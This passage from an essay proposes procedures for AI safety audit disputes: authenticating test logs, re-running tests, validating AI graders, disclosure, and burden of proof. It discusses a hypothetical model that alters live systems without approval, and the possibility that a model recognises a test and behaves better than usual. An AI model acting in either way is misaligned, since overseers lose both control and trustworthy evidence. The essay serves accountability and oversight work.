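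If the auditor doesn't accept the records, the developer has to prove them, and the proof depends on the kind of record. To prove the model version, the developer can produce a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash recorded on the day of the test matches the hash of the checkpoint now in use, the tested model and that checkpoint are almost certainly the same. To prove the instructions and tools, the developer can produce the settings file saved by the testing software and a statement from the engineer who ran the software.

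A hash doesn't help much with completeness. It can show that nobody has changed the folder since the developer calculated the hash, but the developer might have deleted 60 transcripts the day before. A better check is to compare the number of transcripts with a record kept for some other purpose, such as the computing bill or the log of the system that schedules jobs. To check the grading, the auditor needs the grader's exact version and instructions as well as its answers.

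The US federal committee on evidence rules has drafted a tougher requirement for parties who claim that evidence is a deepfake, according to a May 2026 memorandum by its chair (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under draft Rule 901(c), a party alleging that someone fabricated an item with generative AI must first produce enough evidence to support that finding. If it does, the other side must show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues.

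For ordinary evaluation logs, the English notice seems a better model because it requires no evidence from the challenger. The developer can usually prove that a log is authentic with little effort, while an outside auditor has almost no way to find evidence of tampering before seeing the developer's systems. The American threshold makes more sense for an outright accusation that the developer invented its transcripts, which could ruin a company's reputation even if false.

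### An authentic record of a poor test

If the developer proves all four points, the auditor knows what happened in the test but not whether the test measures the danger. Model K's transcripts may be genuine and complete, but they come from tests without the long-term memory that the engineers' version will have. Similarly, DeepMind's awareness tests would have been just as repetitive even if someone had authenticated their logs.

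Courts draw the same distinction, though not always clearly. Dean describes an English appeal, *ECO3 Capital v Ludsin Overseas*, in which the judge distinguished an inaccurate document made on its stated date from one created later. A score sheet that faithfully records a bad measurement belongs in the first category. Furman's committee makes a related point about computer output, noting that an American rule treating some electronic records as self-authenticating "does not assure reliability".

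Another American rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), mixes up authenticity and accuracy. It lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, found nineteen federal opinions discussing the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. In one, a court in Louisiana had to decide whether screenshots of a roof were authentic, and relied on an earlier appeal ruling that called for proof of Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy". As the essay objects, that is a much higher bar than showing that the pictures came from Google Earth.

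In an AI dispute, I expect the opposite mistake, where a developer proves that its records are genuine and then writes as though it had proved the model safe. The parties can avoid this by keeping the two questions in separate documents. A notice to prove requires the developer to show that the log is genuine, while the auditor's answer to the safety case denies the assumption that the test tasks resemble real work.

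### Running the test again

Some disputes will remain after these steps, and another test may be the quickest way to settle them. The procedure below is an illustration, not an existing rule, based on the dispute over whether Model K stays within its permissions when it can remember weeks of earlier work.

1. *The question.* The parties write down one disputed fact: with its memory switched on, the model alters a live system without approval in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.
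2. *The version.* The developer freezes checkpoint 3.1 with its tools and monitors, gives the operator the hash, and keeps everything available until the dispute ends.
3. *The protocol.* The parties agree on the number and type of tasks, the model's settings, what counts as an unapproved change, and what to do with crashed runs.
4. *The pass mark.* They choose it before anyone sees a result. Here it might be no unapproved changes in 3,000 tasks.
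5. *The operator.* Someone with no stake in the outcome picks the tasks from a larger pool that the developer hasn't seen, runs them, and gives both sides every transcript at the same time.

Freezing the disputed version matters because developers replace models quickly. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, warn that a company may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version responsible for the disputed behaviour. Re-testing the newer version might be worthwhile, but it would not establish how the earlier one behaved.

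The pass mark needs careful thought because a model that makes an unapproved change once in 3,000 tasks easily satisfies the developer's claim but would fail this test about 63% of the time. The developer might prefer to pay for a longer test that allows a few failures. It should choose this at the start, because asking for a longer test after a failure looks like an attempt to keep testing until the model passes.

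Memory also creates a difficulty, because running 3,000 separate sessions of several weeks each is impractical. The operator could instead load the model with saved memories from 300 engineers and give it ten tasks from each. But ten tasks that share a memory aren't fully independent, and a loaded memory may not affect the model in the same way as one it built up itself. The parties would have to agree that this substitute is good enough, or record that they disagree.

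A neutral operator can stop either side from choosing convenient tasks or dropping awkward results, but the model may still recognise the test and behave better than usual. If the auditor thinks this is happening, passing the re-test won't settle the dispute, and the auditor should say so before the run.

Once the results are available, an expert from each side should write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they still dispute and why. English courts often order these from opposing experts, but the process can go wrong. In one lung-disease case, according to a headline on Exall's site, an expert seemed to treat the joint report as "more the product of raw negotiation" than of principled reasoning. If one AI expert estimates a failure rate of 0.05% and the other estimates 0.2%, they should explain which transcripts or assumptions account for the gap, and what further result would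 change each expert's mind, rather than compromise on 0.1%.

### When an AI model does the grading

Few auditors can read 3,000 long transcripts, so another AI model will often grade them. The grader can miss a failure or flag a harmless action, and it may have the same blind spots as the audited model if the same developer trained both. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is the closest thing to a rule for this.

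American courts require expert evidence to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid those requirements by submitting an AI system's output without calling an expert. The May 2026 draft in Furman's report would apply the same requirements to that output. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though the court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The draft also requires reasonable notice to the other side.

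Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. The committee published an earlier version for comment in August 2025, rewrote it after mixed responses, and decided in May 2026 not to advance it yet. The *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date it could take effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as now "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, by contrast, has draft rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

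Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would apply only in federal court, and a developer with an expert witness would fall under the existing rule for experts. The committee's explanatory note is still useful to an auditor because it directs judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it.

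A random check of 100 transcripts would reveal little about the failures Model K's grader misses, because almost all of the 100 would be clean. A better check would mix in 100 transcripts known to contain unapproved changes. If the grader caught only 90 of those, its report of no failures in 3,000 tasks would no longer support a rate below 1 in 1,000. Someone other than the developer should prepare the added transcripts. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case about DNA software described by Cen and colleagues, the software's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support.

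Validation of this kind costs money. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the objection that Rule 707 would create an "uneven playing field" by requiring expensive experts. A rule that made small auditors validate every AI grader they used would create the same problem. It would be fairer to let the two sides share one validated grader for the re-test, with people reading every transcript it flags and a sample of the rest.

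### Nearly 500 million requests

These devices can also create more work than they save. *The New York Times* and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. In a joint letter on 1 November 2024, *The New York Times* and *Daily News* asked the court to order OpenAI to identify and admit which of their works it had used to train eight families of models. OpenAI replied that their requests for admission amounted to almost 500 million requests covering nearly 20 million works.

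Both sides had a point. The newspapers had spent 27 person-days searching the training data on OpenAI's systems, and argued that the company holding the data should do the counting. OpenAI said that its answers weren't due for another three weeks, and that it couldn't easily pick out particular articles from several hundred terabytes of text. The newspapers had also made a much more practical suggestion, which was that they would need far less from the inspection if OpenAI admitted training on all, or the vast majority, of their content. That one admission could have replaced a very large number of separate answers.

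An audit procedure could prevent this by capping requests at perhaps 40 per side, unless the decision-maker allows more. For large collections, the parties could use a random sample. For example, an auditor could randomly pick 100 of Model K's transcripts and ask the developer to admit or deny the grade on each. A safety claim is often about a rate, so sampling suits safety disputes better than copyright cases, where the owner of each article may want an answer about that article.

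Developers can abuse the process more easily by denying everything. An order to pay the auditor's costs might not deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so the decision-maker also needs the power, which American courts have, to treat an evasive answer as an admission. The procedure could also require a reason for each denial, which would make a blanket denial more work to write and easier to spot.

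Automatic admissions are riskier for auditors than for developers. A 30-day deadline would have given the six part-time reviewers of DeepMind's safety case roughly 26 working days in total, including the time they needed for the review. A developer's legal department could send them several hundred requests and wait for them to miss the deadline.

One solution is to make silence count only against the party that holds the relevant records. A developer that didn't answer a question about its own checkpoint within 14 days would be treated as admitting the point, and so would an auditor that didn't answer a question about its own test logs. The decision-maker should also let a party withdraw an automatic admission that turns out to be false, unless the other side has relied on it in a way that can't be undone. An auditor that denies a point in good faith and loses shouldn't have to pay the developer's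 legal bill, which could easily be larger than the auditor's whole budget for the review.

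## Deciding what each side must disclose

A request for admission helps an auditor only if the auditor already knows what to ask about. The developer of Model K might admit that 60 transcripts are missing and then refuse to hand them over until the auditor shows that they matter, which the auditor can't do without reading them.

### Needing evidence to get evidence

Cen and colleagues found this "Catch-22" repeatedly in court cases about AI and older automated systems. A challenger can't justify its request for access without more information, and the company doesn't have to provide the information until the challenger justifies the request. They call the result the "privatization of proof", and trace it to seven things that a developer usually has and a challenger usually lacks:

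1. the model, including its weights and the ability to run it on new inputs;
2. data, such as training data and the feedback people gave on the model's answers;
3. documentation that reveals design decisions;
4. logs of how the system behaves in use;
5. expertise;
6. compute, meaning the processing power needed for tests;
7. infrastructure, such as in-house software for running and analysing the model.

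An auditor can do very little with a frontier model's weights if it lacks the hardware to run them, yet most arguments about access concern the model and the data. A lack of expertise is less of a problem for a specialist like METR than for most litigants.

The best evidence of how courts respond comes from TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. Cen and colleagues identified 24 proceedings in which the two sides disputed access to its source code, and courts refused to compel disclosure in 21. The courts that refused did so under several legal tests for scientific evidence, including one that considers whether anyone can test the method.

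Two state appeals over access to TrueAllele's source code reached opposite results. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* in 2015, a California court refused access partly because the defence already seemed to understand the program's method, which patents and articles described. But many different programs can implement the same method, and an error may exist in only one of them. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access in *State v. Pickett*, where the developer had written most of the supporting studies and the version of TrueAllele used was newer than all of them.

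The defence in *Pickett* also had a concrete reason to suspect the code. Reviewers of a similar program, FST, had found that its code left out some of the less informative parts of the DNA. This omission made guilt look more likely than it was, and nobody could have learned of it from the documentation. The reviewers could examine FST's code only because a federal court had ordered its disclosure in 2016. All three courts that granted access to TrueAllele heard arguments of this kind, so the circle seems to break when an earlier disclosure has exposed a fault in a comparable program. An AI auditor could make the same argument if another developer's similar safety tests turned out to be flawed, but the first auditor to investigate a new kind of test would have no earlier finding to cite.

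The figure of 21 out of 24 can't be used to predict outcomes in AI audits, because all of these cases concern one product in criminal trials, and the company that owned the code was usually not a party. Courts can also allow more disclosure. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal case in Idaho about a state program that cut disabled people's care budgets, the plaintiffs obtained the program's training data, its variable weights and each person's inputs and outputs. That program was fairly simple, though, and the state had built it.

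### A three-part test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges ruling on such requests. It draws on existing American rules about relevance and proportionality, but it isn't law.

1. *Need and relevance.* The judge compares what each side has of the seven items. The request fails if the challenger could already prove its case, or if it couldn't prove its case even with everything the company has.
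2. *Benefit and risk.* The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk, then does the same for a baseline, which is the least access that would let the challenger reproduce the elements of its legal claim. The request succeeds at this step if its ratio is at least as high as the baseline's.
3. *Alternatives.* The company may offer a different form of access if it serves the challenger's purpose equally well and doesn't lower the ratio.

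The benefit is what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access on its own. The risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by the chance of that loss.

Suppose 40 engineers have spent two months trying out Model K with its long-term memory switched on. The auditor wants to know whether the model ever alters a live system without approval in these conditions. It could ask for the trial logs, query access (permission to run the model on tasks the auditor chooses) or the model's weights. The auditor can't answer the question with the report it has, which covers only 2,000 tasks without memory, but it could with the developer's access. It therefore passes the first step.

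Query access is a reasonable baseline because it is about the least that would let the auditor reproduce the behaviour. The second step might then look like this:

| Request | Benefit | Possible loss | Chance of loss | Risk | Benefit ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access (baseline) | $2 million | $10 million | 1% | $100,000 | 20 |
| Trial logs | $1.5 million | $5 million | 1% | $50,000 | 30 |
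| Model weights | $4 million | $2 billion | 0.5% | $10 million | 0.4 |

The logs pass and the weights fail. At the third step, the developer could offer to let the auditor read the logs at its offices. The auditor would lose only some convenience, and if the chance of a leak fell to 0.2%, the ratio would rise to 150. A summary written by the developer would be safer still, but it wouldn't be equivalent because the auditor couldn't check it.

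### What an audit would have to change

The baseline for disclosure in a lawsuit depends on a cause of action, a set of facts for which the law lets someone sue. An auditor isn't suing anyone, so the nearest substitute is the developer's written safety claim. The baseline is then the least access that could show whether the claim is true.

Unlike a cause of action, however, a safety claim is written by the developer. The developer could narrow the claim to reduce the access it owes, which is acceptable up to a point because it also promises less. It could also write a claim so vague that nobody knows what access would test it. The decision-maker could then set the baseline by the broadest reasonable reading, which would give developers a reason to be precise. If the audit contract guarantees a level of access, that level should be the minimum regardless of the safety claim.

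The first step of the test also needs changing. Barrett and colleagues argued that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion just by observing a system. A developer that claimed such a rate could therefore end the request at this step by saying that the auditor couldn't prove its case even with full access. This would reward developers for making the least testable claims. An auditor only needs to find out whether the developer's evidence supports the claim, so the first step should be to ask whether access would help with that.

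A deeper problem with the second step is that the answer depends heavily on how someone prices the benefit. Cen and colleagues allow any unit if it is used throughout. In the table, the auditor's benefit from the weights is $4 million, but training a comparable model might cost $400 million. Using that figure raises the ratio to 40, and the request for the weights passes. The developer would reply that the auditor can't get query access to a comparable model without training one either. The baseline then becomes 4,000, and the request fails again.

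The ratio can also penalise an auditor when the developer improves its security. If the developer cuts the risk of query access in half, to $50,000, the baseline doubles to 40. The logs now fail the test, even though they are as useful and as safe to share as before.

Neither number includes effects on the public, who would benefit if the audit caught a dangerous model and suffer if someone stole the weights. The developer also supplies most of the risk estimates. In a lawsuit over Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud, the state agency proposed to open claimants' records one screen at a time, print them and scan the pages. Opposing lawyers said a single database query would be enough. The court didn't settle the technical point, but it made clear that a party can't use control of its data to make the most burdensome method the starting point.

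An audit would do better to keep the three steps and drop the division. The developer would explain in writing what harm the logs could cause, who would cause it, and why safeguards wouldn't prevent it. The auditor would explain what it could learn from the logs that it couldn't learn from query access. A neutral person can compare those explanations without claiming to know that a leak would cost $5 million.

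### Letting auditors see secrets

The arbitration company JAMS (2024) has the most detailed ready-made rule for inspecting an AI system. Its current rules for AI disputes took effect in June 2024. They apply only where the parties have agreed to arbitrate or a court orders arbitration, but an audit contract could adopt them. Under Rule 16.1(b), the disclosing party makes its models, software and training data available to experts in a secured environment it sets up. The experts can't remove any material or information from that environment.

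A JAMS text from two months earlier required both sides to agree on the experts, or let the arbitrator choose them. Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* objected that this seemed to stop a party from sending its own expert. The June text largely fixes that, because the arbitrator now designates an expert only if both parties ask. Another objection still applies, because the rule covers AI systems and "related materials", which might include a company's internal messages about its model. A developer could use that wording to keep ordinary emails in the secure room, where the other side's lawyers couldn't read them.

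An auditor should ask for several other changes before agreeing to the rule. The ban on removing information, read literally, would stop an expert from leaving with test results. The expert should be allowed to take them once the developer has checked them for secrets, and a neutral person should decide any disagreement. The rules also excuse parties from searching backups or producing most metadata unless the other side shows a compelling need. That's reasonable in an ordinary commercial dispute, but a retired model may exist only in a backup, and metadata may be the only record of which checkpoint produced a log. The arbitrator can alter these limits for good cause, but an auditor shouldn't have to depend on that.

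Secure inspection can also amount to a refusal if its terms are too strict. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele's owner offered to let the defence read the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only. The reviewer would have had no electronic devices or internet access, needed $3 million of insurance and faced an automatic $1 million penalty. The court found these terms so burdensome that no meaningful review was possible. Where lawyers also need to see the material, access can instead be limited to a confidentiality ring of named outsiders.

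#### Sandboxes and searches

A sandbox is a closed computing environment where the auditor can run its own programs on the developer's material. OpenAI gave the newspapers suing it two virtual machines for searching its training data. According to Cen and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one machine on 14 November 2024, after more than 150 hours of work. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers couldn't rely on the results to trace their articles. OpenAI blamed improper handling of the sandbox. Whoever was at fault, either the auditor should keep an encrypted copy of its work where the developer can't delete it, or a neutral company should host the sandbox.

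The parties in that case eventually agreed that OpenAI would search its training data for the newspapers' web addresses and for matching sequences of six words. Cen and colleagues say that one type of access can often replace another, and this search is a good example. The newspapers could learn about the data without receiving it, although the search would miss many paraphrased or republished articles.

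#### Staged disclosure

Courts can also order disclosure in stages. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case, the judge used a sample to estimate how useful some backup tapes would be, because restoring them was expensive. The judge then allowed the wider restoration but made the employee pay part of the cost.

An auditor could start with a sample too, but the sample has to be large enough. Suppose the first stage covers 300 randomly chosen tasks from Model K's logs, and the auditor sees the rest only if it finds an unapproved change. If Model K makes unapproved changes in 1 of every 500 tasks, twice the developer's claimed limit, the auditor will find none in the sample about 55% of the time. The auditor should use the sample to choose which logs to read next, and its request should stand even if the sample shows no failures.

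A party can also use the stages tactically. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a case about alleged racial disparities in insurance claims, the first stage only identified the company's automated tools. State Farm then tried to move straight to a decision on whether the case could proceed as a class action, arguing that the evidence so far showed it couldn't. The court refused in June 2025 and ordered the second stage. An audit contract should therefore bar either side from asking for a final decision on a claim before the stage that covers it.

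#### Adverse inference

Cen and colleagues would let a company keep its secrets if it accepts an adverse inference. A developer that refused to show Model K's trial logs would have to accept, for instance, that the logs contain more unapproved changes than its claim allows. The inference should cover only the withheld evidence, since a refusal to share logs is not evidence of whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

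An adverse inference, which assumes that withheld evidence would have hurt the party withholding it, works better in a lawsuit than in an audit. A court can use the inference to decide who wins, but an auditor is trying to find out whether the model is dangerous, and the inference doesn't show what went wrong or how to fix it. A developer might also accept one bad paragraph in an audit report to keep the evidence secret. The inference should therefore be a last resort, and it should have a practical consequence, such as barring the developer from relying on the affected claim when it decides whether to deploy the model.

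### Retired models and deleted logs

None of these methods helps if the evidence no longer exists. The newspapers learned on 15 November 2024, nearly a year after *The New York Times* sued, that OpenAI hadn't been preserving ChatGPT's output logs. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those from chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. The two sides later agreed to end this general duty from 26 September 2025, but OpenAI would still keep the logs it had already saved and future logs connected to web domains the newspapers named.

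The broad order covered private conversations unrelated to newspapers. The later agreement was much narrower, and an audit contract could begin with something like it. For Model K, the developer would preserve checkpoint 3.1, its instructions, tools and monitors, all test transcripts, and a random sample of the logs from daily use. This duty would start on the day the developer makes the safety claim and end 90 days after the final report, unless a dispute is still open.

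Storing an old model is cheap, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up about two terabytes. Keeping it in working order is harder, because it may need old software and a lot of expensive hardware. In an example from Cen and colleagues, a developer says it can't easily run its retired models and offers a search of its training data instead. That might be enough in a copyright case, but no search of the training data would show how often Model K's checkpoint 3.1 exceeds its permissions. The developer should have to keep the disputed version ready to start within, say, a week.

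Companies also delete records routinely. Canada's immigration department deleted the spreadsheets from one visa-processing tool every day. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, the court said that this "may not reflect best practice" but didn't order the department to stop. It would be unfair to draw an adverse inference from a routine deletion made before there was a duty to preserve the record. The contract therefore has to set the date when that duty begins and the developer switches off automatic deletion for the listed items.

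Evidence that the developer never created is a harder case. Job applicants suing the software company Workday asked for data from bias tests of its screening tool. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The applicants pointed to a Workday fact sheet that mentioned statistical testing for bias, but the court accepted Workday's answer. Cen and colleagues warn that decisions like this give companies a reason not to test. Workday also claimed legal privilege over audits that its lawyers had directed, including the underlying data, and the court asked for further argument on that claim.

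A preservation duty can't fix either problem, so the developer also needs a duty to run certain tests and record the results. The contract should state that involving a lawyer doesn't make the results secret, though the lawyer's advice about them can stay private.

### What the auditor must disclose

The developer is entitled to evidence as well. JAMS requires both parties, within 21 days of receiving the claims, to exchange all relevant documents that aren't legally privileged. For an auditor, these would include its prompts, settings and scoring rules, and the records of every run, even those that crashed or found nothing.

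Unreported runs can make an audit misleading. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A report that described only that alarm would look much more worrying than the full results. The number of attempts matters less when the auditor only wants to show that a model can do something. One genuine transcript of Model K altering a live system without approval is enough to show that it can, however many attempts the auditor made. But the developer still needs the total number of attempts to work out how often it happens.

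Both sides should also disclose conflicts of interest. The auditor should disclose its funders, its staff's investments in AI companies and any job offers, including pending ones. The developer should explain how it chose the auditor. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven companies and found that they generally selected the researchers for their own access programmes, which made favouritism more likely.

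Some material should stay private. An employee who spoke to the auditor in confidence could lose their job if the developer saw the interview notes. The auditor should give the notes to the decision-maker and tell the developer only as much of their substance as it needs to respond.

It is harder to decide whether auditors must disclose their test questions. If the developer receives them, they may end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose, and later models may do well only because they were trained on them. If the developer never receives them, it can't check whether they are any good. Klyman and colleagues criticized companies for not releasing reproducible evaluations, which left outsiders unable to validate the companies' internal safety tests. The same criticism would apply to an auditor that kept its test secret permanently.

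One possible compromise, offered here as an illustration, uses a neutral person to hold the questions:

1. Before the run, the auditor gives the neutral person all 500 questions and gives the developer a hash of the file, so that nobody can change the questions later without the developer finding out.
2. After the run, the neutral person randomly picks 50 questions for two of the developer's experts to read in a secure room. These experts must not work on training.
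3. If they show that many of the 50 are faulty, the neutral person opens more.
4. The auditor never uses the opened questions again.

The questions still reach the developer's computers when the auditor runs them on the developer's model, so the developer also has to promise not to train on them and to delete its copies after the dispute. American courts face a similar problem with confidential evidence, which generative AI tools might keep, share or train on. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, counts at least five federal district courts that have issued or analysed orders restricting the use of such evidence in these tools. An order of this kind is hard to enforce, because an auditor would struggle to prove that a later model had been trained on the questions.

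### Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive

Article 9 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will soon give injured people a way out of the circular problem. It creates a disclosure duty for claims about defective products, which now include software. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate.

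Suppose an AI heating controller shuts itself off on a January night and an elderly resident becomes seriously ill. The resident has a temperature record and a hospital report but knows nothing about the software. These documents might well make the claim plausible, and the court could then order the manufacturer to disclose its test results and the controller's logs. The manufacturer could in turn ask for evidence from the resident, such as messages about who last changed the settings, if it showed that it needed the evidence for its defence.

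According to the Directive's preamble (Council of the European Union, 2024), the evidence can include new documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying what it already has. The manufacturer might have to produce a table of every unexplained shutdown, for instance, but this wording doesn't clearly oblige it to run new tests. The court can also require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an easily understandable form, so the defendant couldn't just hand several million log entries to a claimant who can't read them.

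Trade secrets don't excuse a defendant from disclosure. The court must consider them, and it can limit who reads the documents or attends the hearing, or release only redacted versions. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise.

The Directive doesn't say how specific a request must be. It also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, which could be a problem if the heating company licensed its model from an AI developer and didn't have the developer's test results. The resident might also have to sue the developer, as the maker of a defective component.

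The European Union's new rules apply only to products first put on sale or into use from 9 December 2026, so no court had applied Article 9 by the start of that month. Older products stay under the previous law, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring a product under the new one. AI developers update their models often, so older models could soon be covered, though a minor update wouldn't be enough.

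Claimants will also depend on each country's progress on its own legislation, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The deadline for national laws is 9 December 2026. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Croatia adopted its law in June, but Austria had only a ministry's draft and Bulgaria hadn't sent its draft to parliament by 27 November. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that the published drafts differed on the scope of disclosure, even though the Directive is meant to make the law uniform.

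Article 9 gives auditors no rights, because it covers only people claiming compensation in court, but auditors could copy its structure into a contract. Under such a contract, an auditor that gave a specific and plausible reason to doubt a safety claim would be entitled to the relevant evidence without first proving that the evidence would help. For Model K, the missing transcripts and the difference in memory would probably be reason enough. If the developer still refused to disclose it, the decision-maker would presume only that the safety claim lacked support, not that the model was dangerous.

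## Assigning the burden and standard of proof

Even when a developer discloses all its evidence, the decision-maker may be unable to tell whether a claim is true. The party with the burden of persuasion then loses, as the restaurant did when the two engineers were equally convincing. In an AI audit, whoever designs the statistical test assigns this burden, sometimes without noticing.

### Two presumptions, one set of results

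Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The tester starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. Cen and Alur compare this default to a legal presumption. The auditor has to prove non-compliance if the tester presumes that the model complies with a requirement, while the developer has to prove compliance if the tester presumes that it doesn't. In their notation, a model *f* complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. In the example below, *g*(*f*) is the model's failure rate minus the permitted rate.

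Suppose Model K's developer also claims that no more than 1% of the programs the model writes contain a serious security hole. An auditor has the model write 100 programs and finds serious holes in 2 of them. Both sides have accepted a 5% test, so whoever carries the burden must show a result that would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the presumption were true.

- *If the decision-maker presumes compliance*, the auditor must show that a compliant model would rarely fail this often. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of two or more failures in 100 runs is about 0.26. The auditor loses.
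- *If the decision-maker presumes non-compliance*, the developer must show that a model at the limit would rarely fail this little. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of two or fewer failures is about 0.92. The developer loses.

With only 100 runs, the presumption decides the outcome for any count from zero to three failures. The auditor needs four failures to prove its case. The developer can't prove its case even with none, because a model at the 1% limit gets through 100 runs without a failure about 37% of the time. With no failures, the developer needs at least 299 runs, the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. It needs 473 runs with one failure and 628 with two.

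Small tests therefore favour whichever side doesn't carry the burden of proof. If Model K's true failure rate were 2%, double the limit, the auditor would find four or more failures in 100 runs only about 14% of the time. But if the developer carries the burden, a model within the limit can fail the test. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would complete 299 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time, so its developer should choose a longer test that allows a few failures.

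### How the burden changes what developers do

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, requires an independent auditor to check automated hiring tools for bias every year. The city's rules require enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but they don't specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes compliance, an employer does best by releasing as little data as possible, since more data can only help the auditor prove bias. If the auditor instead presumes non-compliance, the employer needs to supply enough data to show the tool is fair.

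The city's wording causes another problem because a statistically significant result can reject the null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. Suppose a tool is fair, and the auditor presumes so but keeps asking for data until the result is significant. The audit will either never end or end by wrongly finding the tool unfair.

A developer that carries the burden of proof still has no reason to volunteer evidence that hurts its case. It might run 1,000 tests and share only the best 299. Placing the burden on developers encourages them to produce more evidence, but it can't replace a duty to disclose every run.

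The burden also affects which developers apply for approval. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator that announces a pass mark and a company that then decides whether to apply and how large a trial to run, with drug approval as the main example. A looser pass mark attracts weaker products. A company that knows its product is worse than the existing ones will, if it applies, run the smallest trial allowed and hope to pass by chance. A stricter pass mark deters more of these companies, but it also deters some makers of good products, especially cheap drugs and drugs for rare diseases, which would earn little.

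The same calculation looks worrying for AI. Suppose a test of 299 runs costs $1 million and releasing the model would earn $200 million. A developer whose model fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing, worth almost $10 million, so the test is worth taking. At a 2% failure rate, the chance drops to about 0.24%, worth roughly $480,000, which is less than the test costs. But if release would earn $10 billion, even the worse model is worth testing. Hossain and colleagues found that the usual 5% threshold fits the median revenues in three large categories of drugs reasonably well. That gives little reason to think it would fit frontier AI, where revenue can be enormous relative to the cost of a test.

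Retries make this worse, just as unreported runs make an auditor more likely to raise a false alarm. Cen and Alur list repeated testing among the limits of their approach, and an audit contract would need to require a count of every attempt.

A developer can also exploit how the regulator defines failure. Suppose a model may leak private data in at most 2% of tasks and delete files in at most 2%. One model leaks data in 3% of tasks and never deletes files, while another deletes files in 3% and never leaks data, so each breaks a limit. A developer that sends half its tasks to each model has a rate of 1.5% for each failure and passes, although 3% of tasks still go wrong.

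*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a regulator can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convex means that any random mixture of failing models also fails. In the example, a single 2% limit on both kinds of failure combined would restore convexity. The proof assumes that providers act rationally for profit, so it does not cover a developer that is reckless or mistaken about its own model.

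### What each mistake costs

The 5% in these tests is only a convention. A better way to set the standard of proof is to compare the cost of blocking a safe model, *D*, with the cost of releasing a dangerous one, *H*. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Releasing it has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

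*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*).

If releasing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one, a model should be blocked when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/20, or 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual civil standard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives a formula of the same form for criminal trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90%. The weighting is reversed for a potentially dangerous model, because failing to act on a real danger is worse than acting on a false alarm.

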